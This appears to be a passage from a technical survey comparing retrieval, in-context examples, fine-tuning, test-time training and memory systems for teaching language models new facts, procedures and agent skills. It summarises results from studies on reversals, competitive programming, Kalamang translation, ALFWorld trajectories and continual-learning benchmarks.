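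Suppose a model practises the question "Who did Plato teach?" during training. Afterwards, it can answer that question with or without the text "Plato taught Aristotle" in its prompt. The text also answers a question the model didn't practise, "Who taught Aristotle?", which the model can answer with the text in its prompt but usually not without it. Retrieval puts the text back in the prompt, so the model can answer both questions. The developer then doesn't have to predict the second question in advance, as they would if they trained the model on generated inferences.

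To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some mappings appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the training examples that used it to encode messages. The models could recite the definitions, and they could use these mappings to encode messages when the definition was in the prompt, but they got almost none right without it. They also failed on the reversals of 200 facts they had seen in only one direction, despite having seen 19,800 other facts in both.

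The researchers then trained and tested models with retrieved documents in the prompt. Each prompt included at least one relevant document, usually among random ones. These models did very well on both tests. Adding only irrelevant documents made little difference, so the gain did not come from longer prompts.

The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When no training document showed a fact together with its reversal, accuracy on reversals was about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt, and the equivalent figure for codebooks was about 6%. Large pretrained models have presumably seen many passages that state the same fact in two ways, which would explain why they can reverse facts in a prompt without special training.

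Retrieval helped less with longer tasks. In a simulated maze, an agent had to reach objects that it had often passed but that had never been its goal. Records of earlier episodes improved its success rate, but it still did much worse than with familiar goals.

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the relevant documents, so they didn't test whether a search would find them. That matters little for a simple reversal, because a keyword search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds the sentence about her son whichever name comes first. Search is harder when the answer combines two facts, since the second document may share no words with the question, as with the numeric key for the Stata building.

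### When training on a description is enough

In other experiments, models have sometimes used training text in ways they had not practised. In one that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, a model learned from separate documents that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, the model sometimes answered in German. They suggest that a chain of word associations could produce this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

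Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence, involving procedures, in *Programming by Backprop*. They wrote short Python functions with made-up names that perform arithmetic on a whole number. They first trained a model on the code of 100 functions and worked examples of running them, then on only the code of 100 new functions. When they asked for the new functions' results by name, without the code in the prompt, Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time. After either stage alone, accuracy was low or negligible, so the model had to learn how code relates to results before training on new code was useful.

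The code for one function could teach the model about as much as 100 worked examples of that function. A description can also be less misleading than examples. Training GPT-4o on examples of new ciphers that overrepresented certain letter shifts made it less accurate on the other shifts. Training on the cipher's code gave more even accuracy across shifts, and training on both worked best. In another test, models followed invented grammars without writing out any reasoning, even though they knew the grammars only from lists of rules.

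This is hard to reconcile with the codebook results, where models had also practised applying definitions but still failed on the symbols they had not used. The obvious differences are that the codebook models were small and had no pretraining. They also had to give the encoded message immediately. Cook and colleagues' models did better when they could work through a function step by step, though the larger ones had some success without doing so. Neither test requires a reversal. The function's name comes before its code in training, so the model can recall the code in the order it learned it.

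A model can carry out a procedure it has only read about in training, so the strong version of the latent-learning claim is wrong. But all the models were less reliable when they had to recall a function from training than when its code was in the prompt. The method also needed many different phrasings of the request that introduced the code, and plain-English descriptions of the functions worked less well than Python. The first stage alone used 3,000 worked examples. A company with one new reporting procedure would get better results, with much less work, by putting the procedure in the prompt.

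## How far do worked examples carry to new problems?

When a company has no written procedure for a task, it often has solved examples. The analyst's company might keep a folder of past questions with the SQL queries that experts wrote for them. A developer can put some of these in the prompt or train the model on them. Either way, the benefit depends on how closely a new question resembles a solved one.

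### One solved problem at five distances

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far worked examples carry in competitive programming, where a program either passes a set of tests or fails. They chose 64 problems that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, could solve only some of the time, each with a worked solution in Python. They then tested the model at five levels of distance from these problems. The first level was the same problem, the second was the same problem with an answer in C++, and the third was the same task with a new story. The fourth used a different problem from the same broad family, such as graph theory, and the fifth used problems with no intended connection.

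In one of the original problems, a girl has to cross a two-row maze whose cells turn to lava and back. In the new story, a maintenance trolley has to reach its depot along two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The same program solves both. In the partner problem from the same family, the task is to find the smallest number of buses between two cities, which needs a different method.

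Zhang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, which here rewards the model's own programs only when they pass all the tests. Longer training tends to improve both recall of the original problems and performance on new ones, so they chose saved versions of the models that solved about the same share of the originals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed. On the original problems, this was about 60% for both trained models.

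| Method | Same problem | Answer in C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Matching example in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |

A matching example in the prompt helped almost as much with a new story as with the original one. Supervised fine-tuning kept about half of its gain in C++ and almost none with a new story. Reinforcement learning was the only method that improved results on different problems. With longer training, it also did better in C++ than the example in the prompt, reaching 63%, but it reached only 43% on the new stories.

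Reinforcement learning's advantage is less certain on different problems than on similar ones. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 original problems, and again with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, all methods scored close to one another at the two farthest levels. Each level also had only 64 problems, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

### Finding the right example

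The researchers supplied the matching example themselves, so the scores for the prompt assume perfect retrieval. They also tested ordinary ways of finding the example among the 64. For the new stories, an embedding search picked the right example 47.5% of the time, and the model then solved 44% of the problems. Reranking the top 20 results with a language model raised these figures to 78% and 55%. When a language model read all 64 problem statements at once, about 28,000 tokens, it always picked the right example, and the score matched the one with perfect retrieval. A company with thousands of solved cases would have to narrow them down before using this method.

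Giving the model a random example instead of none lowered the pass rate from 26% to 21% on the original problems and from 22% to 10% on the unrelated ones. The cause is unclear, but it doesn't seem to be the length of the worked reasoning, since examples containing only code did about as badly on unrelated problems.

Better search would not have fixed the poor results at the two far levels. When the oracle supplied the intended partner from the same family, the model still scored 17%, below the 24% it scored with no example. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to retrieval, because no search method could find that partner. The families may instead be too broad, since the maze and the bus routes are both graph problems but have little else in common.

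Explaining the example better helped when the two problems shared a solution. Adding pseudocode and a note that only the story had changed raised the pass rate on new stories from 64% to 80%. On problems from the same family, the pass rate stayed at about 10% with similar additions.

### What the trained model copied

Supervised fine-tuning transferred badly, apparently because training the model to reproduce Python solutions damaged its C++. 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning.

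On the original problems, supervised fine-tuning cut the number of failures caused by choosing the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62. With new stories, the fine-tuned model had 172 such failures, almost as many as the original model's 177. It had connected each algorithm to the wording of a problem, much as the models in the reversal experiments connected a fact to the order of its sentence. Reinforcement learning reduced these failures to 125.

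Much of the damage came from training the model to copy someone else's solutions. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on its own correct solutions, only 6.8% of its C++ programs failed to compile, and it kept more of its gain at the farther levels. This method and reinforcement learning both need a way to check answers automatically. A company can compare a SQL query's result with an expert's, but it can't easily check a written recommendation.

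### Learning a pattern from many strings

Programming problems mix knowledge, reasoning and code. But in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) isolated pattern learning with artificial languages. Each language is a set of number or letter strings that follow a grammar. In one grammar, for example, one unit is either "9 8 7" or "8 7", another is either "6 5" or "6 4 5", and other rules determine which orders of units are allowed. The models received between 1 and 1,024 correct strings, either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions.

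To compare fine-tuning with in-context learning, the researchers tested whether a model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one random error. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a correct string scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With in-context learning on up to 32 examples, family averages for AUC ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen, and larger models did not always score higher. A few models, including Qwen 2.5-7B, came close to their fine-tuned scores.

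Fine-tuning lost its advantage over examples in the prompt when Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after the model had learned it. Both methods did well on the closest variant, which had one changed rule, and badly on the more distant ones. The poor results are not very surprising, because neither the prompt nor the training data contained any information about the new rules. The obvious remedy would be to provide new examples, which a developer can do in a prompt without retraining.

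In-context learning also worked worst with tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining, even when the grammar stayed the same, while fine-tuning still worked with them. Nonsense words had a similar effect in the experiments on missed inferences. A company whose data consists of unusual internal codes may therefore get less from examples in the prompt than tests in plain English suggest.

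### Four demonstrations against a trained module

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared worked examples in the prompt with LoRA on nine behaviours, again with 18 models. The prompt contained four examples, while the LoRA module learned from 160 others. The table gives the average improvement over the original model in percentage points.

| Kind of behaviour | Four examples in the prompt | LoRA |
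|---|---|---|
| Style, such as answering in French or like a pirate | 30 | 57 |
| Simple rules, such as returning the last word | 60 | 94 |
| Arbitrary mappings, such as a table of word pairs | 2 | 87 |

The gap in style is partly due to the scoring, which rewarded pirate and grumpy-critic answers for using the same words as a reference answer. After reading four examples, several models talked like pirates in almost every answer but scored lower than LoRA because their wording differed from the reference.

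The result for arbitrary mappings is harder to explain. The prompt included the whole 26-entry table, and capable models can normally look up an entry in a short table. The researchers used a plain-text format in which the model had to continue a pattern, and the models might have done much better with a direct instruction to use the table. Still, the result shows that putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

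To test what LoRA adds, Gröger and colleagues trained a single fixed vector for each layer and added it to the model's internal state, whatever the question. Averaged over 17 standard tasks, such as classifying news and answering science questions, this scored 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original model. A fixed vector can't perform a different calculation for each question, so the frozen model must already have been doing those calculations. On such tasks, fine-tuning seems mostly to bring out abilities the model already had. The conclusion is weaker for the arbitrary mappings, where the fixed vectors also gained 68 points, because no model could have known the table in advance and the vectors must have stored at least part of it.

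The effect of examples in the prompt depends more on the question than LoRA's effect does. Replacing the four examples with the average change they made to the model's internal state kept only 46% of their gain on simple rules, while the same replacement for LoRA kept 89% of its gain. This fits the earlier derivation, in which text in the prompt acts like a weight change that differs for every token.

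### Translation from one grammar book

Kalamang, the sparsely documented language in the earlier test of compressed caches, is a good case for comparing explanations with examples. Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test, *Machine Translation from One Book*, in 2023. A model translates between English and Kalamang, which it has not learned in pretraining, using a 500-page grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs. The grammar was written for linguists and mixes explanations with more than 1,000 translated examples. The original results suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading it.

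In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the examples and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures matching characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| In the prompt | Length (thousands of words) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
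| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone scored as well as the whole book for translation into English, and achieved most of the book's score for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to vocabulary, since the book's explanations also contain some of the test's words. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. They found the same pattern with Nepali and Guarani. Adding a structured list of grammatical features, such as word-order rules, to the examples helped slightly when the task was to recognise a correctly ordered Kalamang sentence, so the model could make some use of grammar on a grammatical task.

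The comparison with fine-tuning gave mixed results. When translating into Kalamang, NLLB, a small translation model, scored 34.2 after training on the book's sentence pairs, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same pairs in its prompt. Into English, Gemini led by 33.1 to 28.6. These are different models, however, and Gemini itself scored 6 to 12 points lower when fine-tuned on the pairs than when given them in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did best with both training and examples in the prompt. Into Kalamang, it scored 18.5 after LoRA training, 20.3 with annotated sentence pairs in the prompt, and 28.8 with both. These scores are not fully comparable, because only the prompt-only score came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

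Later work disagrees about how much grammatical explanations can help. Hus and Anastasopoulos tried grammar books for 16 languages in 2024. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes their gains as modest for the number of tokens, while *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls some of the translations into English "almost usable". *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) disputes the stronger claim that models can't use a grammar. It tested artificial languages, where a model can't rely on similarity to a language it knows, and found that models could translate from a description of the rules. With a 500-page book, a model must also find the relevant rule. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) identifies both finding the relevant rule and applying complex rules as bottlenecks. Aycock and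 colleagues used models from 2024, so today's much stronger models may get more from the explanations.

### Practice on other languages

A developer can also train a model on other languages so that it learns to use a dictionary and examples. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and, where available, two excerpts from a grammar. The training languages included four varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland, and seven languages from grammar books. The reward in reinforcement learning was the translation's chrF score. The table gives chrF scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the reference material in the prompt.

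| Training | Romansh varieties in training | Other Romansh varieties | Kalamang | Four other new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| Supervised | 60.2 | 54.6 | 28.6 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 47.9 | 34.6 | 24.8 |

As in the programming experiment, supervised training on reference answers worked best close to the training data and failed far from it. It made the model much worse on the four other new languages, which included Wolof and Dinka. The model had partly memorised Romansh, since it still scored 46 on the training varieties without reference material in the prompt, compared with 30 after reinforcement learning.

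The reinforcement-trained model's score on Kalamang fell by about half without its reference material. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested models with one component missing, the score fell from 34.6 to 26.3 without the dictionary, to 27.3 without the sentence pairs, and only to 33.2 without the grammar excerpts. The small drop without the grammar excerpts agrees with the finding about the book, but the software picked the two excerpts by matching strings of characters, so they may often have been about the wrong rule.

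### Training on the examples in the prompt

The strongest case for updating weights on the target comes from tasks that are new to the model and have only a few examples. Each puzzle in the ARC set shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues achieved the best results at the time with *test-time training*, which trains a temporary LoRA module for each puzzle.

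If a puzzle has three pairs, the model first practises predicting the output of the third with the other two in its prompt, and then does the same for the first and second. Training minimises

L(φ) = −Σ log p(y_i | C₋ᵢ, x_i; φ),

where x_i and y_i are the input and output of pair i, C₋ᵢ contains all the other pairs in random order, and φ stands for the weights, which change only through LoRA. The model then solves the new grid with all three pairs in its prompt. Leaving out the pair being predicted stops the model from just copying the answer.

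In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared this with other methods on the same models. They also tested training a KV cache initialized from the worked examples. The ARC results are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with ten examples each, are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | ARC (% correct) | Training time per puzzle (seconds) | BIG-Bench Hard (% correct) |
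|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1.0 | 0 | 40.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.3 | 0 | 50.4 |
| LoRA | 13.5 | 14 | 51.7 |
| Test-time training | 23.8 | 56 | 57.8 |
| Trained cache | 23.8 | 26 | 57.9 |
| Test-time training, then a trained cache | 25.8 | 63 | 58.2 |

Plain LoRA training, which apparently leaves the other examples out of the prompt, did no better than showing the model the examples. The large gain came from training the model to use the examples and then keeping them in the prompt. Training the cache instead, which leaves the weights unchanged, worked equally well in half the time. In one puzzle, the model with an untrained cache applied the rule that some crosses should be completed in red, but it also painted over black squares. After 200 training steps, it left the black squares unchanged.

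The low ARC scores come from a very small model without the extra puzzle variants or voting among answers that can raise results, so they don't indicate how well current systems solve such puzzles. The model also could not solve any of the 400 test puzzles until Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 400 others, and the temporary update then added to the gains from that training.

### Hundreds of examples

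Larger context windows allow hundreds of examples in the prompt, which removes some of fine-tuning's advantage in data. In the Kalamang test, Aycock and colleagues added 400 sentence pairs to the roughly 1,200 from the book, and both prompting and training gave better results. With all the pairs in the prompt, Gemini's score rose from 26.6 to 33.4 into Kalamang and from 33.1 to 38.5 into English. Training NLLB on the extra pairs raised its score from 34.2 to 38.7 into Kalamang and from 28.6 to 36.9 into English.

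Choosing examples for each question can matter more than fitting them all into the prompt, at least with a model from 2024. For translation into Kalamang, a prompt with a few retrieved pairs for each word of the sentence scored 38.9, compared with 26.6 for a prompt with the full list from the book, and used about a twentieth of the text. For translation into English, the two prompts scored about the same.

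Fine-tuning can also go over the same examples many times. Ghosh and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes. When they repeated examples in the prompt instead, results got worse because the copies took up space that new examples could have used. In most of their models, fine-tuning's lead on the original language grew with the number of examples. Lu and colleagues likewise found that a trained cache's advantage over an ordinary prompt on BIG-Bench Hard grew as the number of examples rose from 25 to 100.

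Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompts with many examples did better than fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models lost some of their general understanding of language. A long prompt avoids that loss but adds computation to every query unless the server caches it. Computation grows even faster with test-time training, because each practice question has all the other examples in its prompt. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly quadruples the text the model processes in one round of training.

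## Can past attempts stand in for training, and can a model be trained to use them?

A worked example usually pairs a question with its answer, but an agent's job can take dozens of steps, and few people write those down. The agent's software can log them automatically. If the analyst's agent needed twelve queries to find the right sales table yesterday, it could read that log today and go straight to the table. Developers can put such logs in the prompt unchanged, train a model to use them, or have a model condense them into notes.

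### Retrieving whole attempts

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues store each attempt as a *trajectory*,

τ = (task, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T),

where each o is something the environment shows the agent and each a is an action the agent takes in response. Their main test environment is ALFWorld, the simulated household mentioned earlier. A typical task is to put a candle in a drawer. The agent writes commands such as "go to toilet 1", and the simulator describes what is there. The researchers save trajectories as raw chat logs, including failed ones, without summarising them.

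When a new task arrives, an embedding search finds the K stored tasks with the most similar descriptions. The software places their trajectories at the start of the prompt, each labelled as a success or a failure.

ALFWorld has six types of task. The researchers called three easy (putting an object somewhere, cleaning it first, and examining it under a lamp) and three hard (heating an object, cooling one, and placing two). The trajectories came from scripted expert programs supplied with the simulator. The table gives the success rate of a frozen Ministral 3-8B, an open model, with four trajectories in the prompt, for each set of task types the search could draw on.

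| Trajectories available | Easy tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| All six types | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Easy types only | 63.0 | 7.1 | 37.6 |
| Hard types only | 40.2 | 62.8 | 50.5 |

Retrieval raised overall success from 4.5% to 64.2% without any training. Some of the gain probably came from seeing how to write valid commands, since trajectories of hard tasks also helped a lot on easy ones. But with only easy trajectories available, success on hard tasks fell to 7.1%. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues point out that hard tasks often contain easy ones. A trajectory of heating a potato also shows how to pick it up and put it down, but a trajectory of putting a candle in a drawer doesn't show how to use a microwave.

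The gains were smaller in ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science tasks such as melting a substance or growing a plant. The best success rate rose from 10.4% to 35.2%, and increasing the number of trajectories from two to four added less than a percentage point.

Retrieval increases running time much less than it increases prompt length. On ALFWorld, adding four trajectories increased the average prompt from 490 tokens to 5,598, but total running time rose by only 28% because the agent needed an average of 26 steps per task instead of 48. Without guidance, an agent uses up most of its 50-step limit. With two trajectories, running time rose by 6%.

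Searching again before every action gave mixed results. On hard tasks with all trajectories available, it lowered success from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest that the agent gets confused when its earlier actions stay in the prompt but the trajectories that guided them disappear. Formatting can have an even larger effect. Qwen 2.5-7B scored 83.6% with four trajectories written as JSON, a structured data format, and 1.5% with the same trajectories written as plain text.

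The 83.6% is well above the published scores of 33.6% to 42.7% for agents with more elaborate memory software on the same model. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of simple retrieval, because the stored trajectories were expert demonstrations, while Reflexion, the best of the other systems, relies on an agent's written reflections on its own attempts. The researchers also suspect that ALFWorld was in Qwen 2.5-7B's pretraining data, since the model succeeded on 29.9% of tasks with no help, compared with 5.2% for a closely related model.

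### Training a model to use the trajectories

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues then trained LoRA modules on successful attempts at the easy task types only. They trained one module on the attempts alone and another on the same attempts with two retrieved trajectories in each prompt. When testing on hard tasks, they made trajectories of hard tasks available for retrieval but did no further training. The table gives Ministral's success rates in percent.

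| Method | ALFWorld easy | ALFWorld hard | ScienceWorld easy | ScienceWorld hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without training | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| LoRA without retrieval | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| LoRA, with retrieval added at use | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| LoRA trained with retrieval | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

On easy ALFWorld tasks, the trained versions' scores differ by only one task out of 73, so a test limited to familiar task types would have given no reason to prefer one. On the 61 hard tasks, their scores differ widely. Ordinary LoRA scored below the untrained model with retrieval, though that gap could be due to chance. Adding retrieval to the ordinary LoRA model nearly doubled its score, and training with retrieval added another 21 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 34).

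The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both models trained on the same attempts and could retrieve the same trajectories during the test. They differed only in whether their training prompts included retrieved trajectories. Neither model had trained on heating or cooling anything, so the extra 21 points must come from better use of the trajectories in the prompt.

The LoRA modules had rank 8 and changed only the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that such training teaches a model few new facts, but this may matter little when the facts stay in the prompt.

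On hard ALFWorld tasks, Gemma 3-4B scored 4.9% with retrieval alone and 3.3% with ordinary LoRA plus retrieval, but 73.8% after training with retrieval. On hard ScienceWorld tasks, it scored between 6% and 8% with every method. Two Qwen models reached 90.2% and 91.8% on hard ALFWorld tasks after training with retrieval, but both scored only 29.7% on ScienceWorld. The method therefore works much better on ALFWorld's household tasks, which repeat a few procedures, than on ScienceWorld's more varied experiments.

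Training also had to continue longer than usual. Developers often stop when prediction error on held-out examples begins to rise, but in these tests, success on unseen task types often kept improving well after that point. The researchers therefore trained for a fixed 10 passes on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping early protected a model's existing facts, so a developer who wants to train longer and preserve those facts may have to check for forgetting separately.

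### Where the trajectories come from

The 88.5% result depends on a collection of 1,805 expert attempts at the hard task types. The ordinary LoRA model's training data and prompt contained no information about those types, so its score of 34.4% doesn't show what fine-tuning could achieve with the same attempts.

The results for Qwen 2.5-7B can be roughly compared. After training with retrieval, its easy and hard scores average 87.3%, weighted by the number of test tasks. The plain LoRA run scored 94.1% on the official test, apparently after training on all six task types. If a company already has expert records of every kind of job, training on them without retrieval may work at least as well. Retrieval has the advantage when the records arrive later, since the agent can use them immediately.

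Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues also tested less convenient collections. The table shows Ministral's success rates on hard ALFWorld tasks. These are averages over three runs, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier results.

| Trajectories available | Retrieval without training (%) | LoRA, with retrieval added at use (%) | LoRA trained with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,805 expert attempts at the hard types | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
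| Five expert attempts at each hard type | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Attempts by a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model | 44.3 | 65.6 | 90.2 |
| Expert attempts at the easy types only | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| The agent's own failed attempts | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

Fifteen expert attempts, five for each hard type, gave most of the benefit. A company could realistically collect that many by recording an experienced employee. Attempts by a larger model worked almost as well as the scripted expert's, which is not very surprising given that the larger model succeeded in 68.6% of its recorded attempts and the expert in 62.2%.

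The result with failed attempts is more striking. Although every first attempt had failed, the model succeeded on the second twice as often as it did with no trajectories. The researchers interpret this as learning from mistakes. A simpler explanation is that a failed attempt still contains facts that are useful for a second try at the same task, such as which cupboards were empty. The first attempts also seem to have come from the model before fine-tuning, since the trained model succeeds about 31% of the time without any trajectories. So the test shows that a trained model can use a weaker model's failures, but not that an agent can improve over many rounds.

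Relevant failed attempts were also more useful than irrelevant successful ones. Adding expert attempts at easy tasks to the failed attempts lowered the success rate from 60.7% to 41.0%, presumably because the prompt had room for only two attempts and the expert ones displaced some of the failed ones.

In ScienceWorld, adding failed attempts to the expert collection lowered the success rate of the model trained with retrieval from 47.9% to 29.7%. That model also depended heavily on having something to retrieve. With an empty collection, it scored 3.1%, compared with 14.6% for ordinary LoRA. Gemma had a similar problem on hard ALFWorld tasks, where its score fell from 73.8% to 4.9%.

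### How similar should the training examples be?

Retrieval-aware fine-tuning began with the original RAG system, which used documents rather than past attempts. RAFT, a 2024 method, trained models to use documents from a specialised field. Whether the model retrieves documents or past attempts, the developer has to decide what to put in the training prompts, and that choice affects how much the model later relies on retrieved material.

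*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with solved examples. As in test-time training on the ARC puzzles, the models learned to predict each answer with other solved examples in the prompt, here up to five. The researchers varied only how they chose those examples, then tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, text-to-SQL and turning spoken-style requests in several languages into commands.

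Models fine-tuned with random examples in the prompt learned to ignore them. Their translation accuracy hardly changed with the similarity of the examples, and when a close match was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. Random examples rarely help, so training on them does little to teach a model to use examples. Models always given the most similar examples during fine-tuning used close matches well, but did worse than the other fine-tuned models when there was no close match.

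Always training on similar examples also encouraged the model to copy them. If the analyst asks for March refunds and the prompt contains a query for February refunds, the model should reuse the query's structure and change the month. A model that copies the old query will return February's figures.

Malu and colleagues measured this tendency by putting a paraphrase of the question among the examples and then shuffling the answers so that every example had the wrong one. A model that matches questions should give the answer now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others. The models trained on similar examples gave one of the other answers more often. The prompts are deliberately unnatural, so the result indicates a tendency rather than an error rate in ordinary use.

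To address this, the researchers mixed the training prompts. Some contained only random examples, some contained only similar ones, and others had one similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the question with the correct answer to some prompts, in case the collection had no close match. The resulting models did well, or close to the best, at every level of similarity. On text-to-SQL with databases not used in training, this mixture gave the highest accuracy throughout.

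These results may explain why the ScienceWorld model depends on retrieval. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues trained it with the closest trajectories in every prompt, so it had little practice working without relevant examples. Including some empty or irrelevant collections in training might make such a model more robust, though it would add some training time.

### Turning attempts into notes and prompts

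Each ALFWorld trajectory adds more than a thousand tokens to the prompt, and many of its details apply only to one room. Instead of keeping the whole trajectory, an agent can write down what it learned. *CLIN* (2023) was an early frozen agent that improved by updating its memory after each trial. On repeated ScienceWorld tasks, it beat Reflexion by 23 percentage points. Its memory also raised its first-attempt performance on new tasks by 13 points, and further updates added another 7.

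*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that general lessons transferred better than full logs between different kinds of coding tasks. In one case, an agent copied commands from the log of a house-price prediction task, and they didn't work in the new setting. A note from the same task, to check how the work would be graded and which data were available, was useful in both settings. Full logs worked well in ALFWorld, where every task uses the same commands. Notes seem more useful when details such as commands differ between tasks.

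An agent can also rewrite the instructions it follows. *GEPA* (2025) has a language model read records of attempts, work out in words what went wrong, and propose a new prompt. It then tests the new prompt and repeats the process. To avoid settling too early on one approach, it keeps every prompt that does best on at least one problem. The invented scores below show why this helps.

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average |
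|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

*GEPA* keeps all three prompts and picks one at random to revise next. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would continue from B and lose whatever made A good at the first problem and C good at the second. *GEPA* can also merge ideas from different prompts.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, by an average of 6% over six tasks and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA needed as few as about 700. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a score, while a written diagnosis can identify the step that failed. This is a strong reason to try prompt revision first when attempts are expensive. The comparison doesn't show which method would do better with unlimited attempts.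 The model also has to process the evolved prompt with every query, which a weight update avoids.

Repeated revision can also undo earlier progress. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Improvements built on one another only when the procedure also checked for regressions, or losses of abilities the agent already had. Without that check, the optimiser tended to find shortcuts that did not generalise. A developer can guard against this by keeping a set of old tasks and rejecting any revision that fails them.

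*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), another method from 2025, maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each task. In *MUSE* (2026), ACE's memory from one scientific coding benchmark improved an agent's results on another. But ACE did much worse in a broader test of learning over time.

### Does memory help over a series of tasks?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents long series of related problems in six fields. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

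A strong model could score well on such a series without learning anything from it. The researchers therefore also ran each system with no access to earlier problems and calculated its *gain*,

gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where r_memory and r_fresh are the average scores with and without access to earlier problems, and r_max is the highest possible score. If an agent saves 40% of its queries when starting fresh and 55% with memory, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25% of the possible improvement.

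The table shows the gain and the average cost per series for systems built on two models from early 2026.

| Model | Memory | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the prompt | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model rewrites | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2 | 18.3 |
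| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the prompt | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which condenses long histories | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model rewrites | 7.8 | 14.3 |

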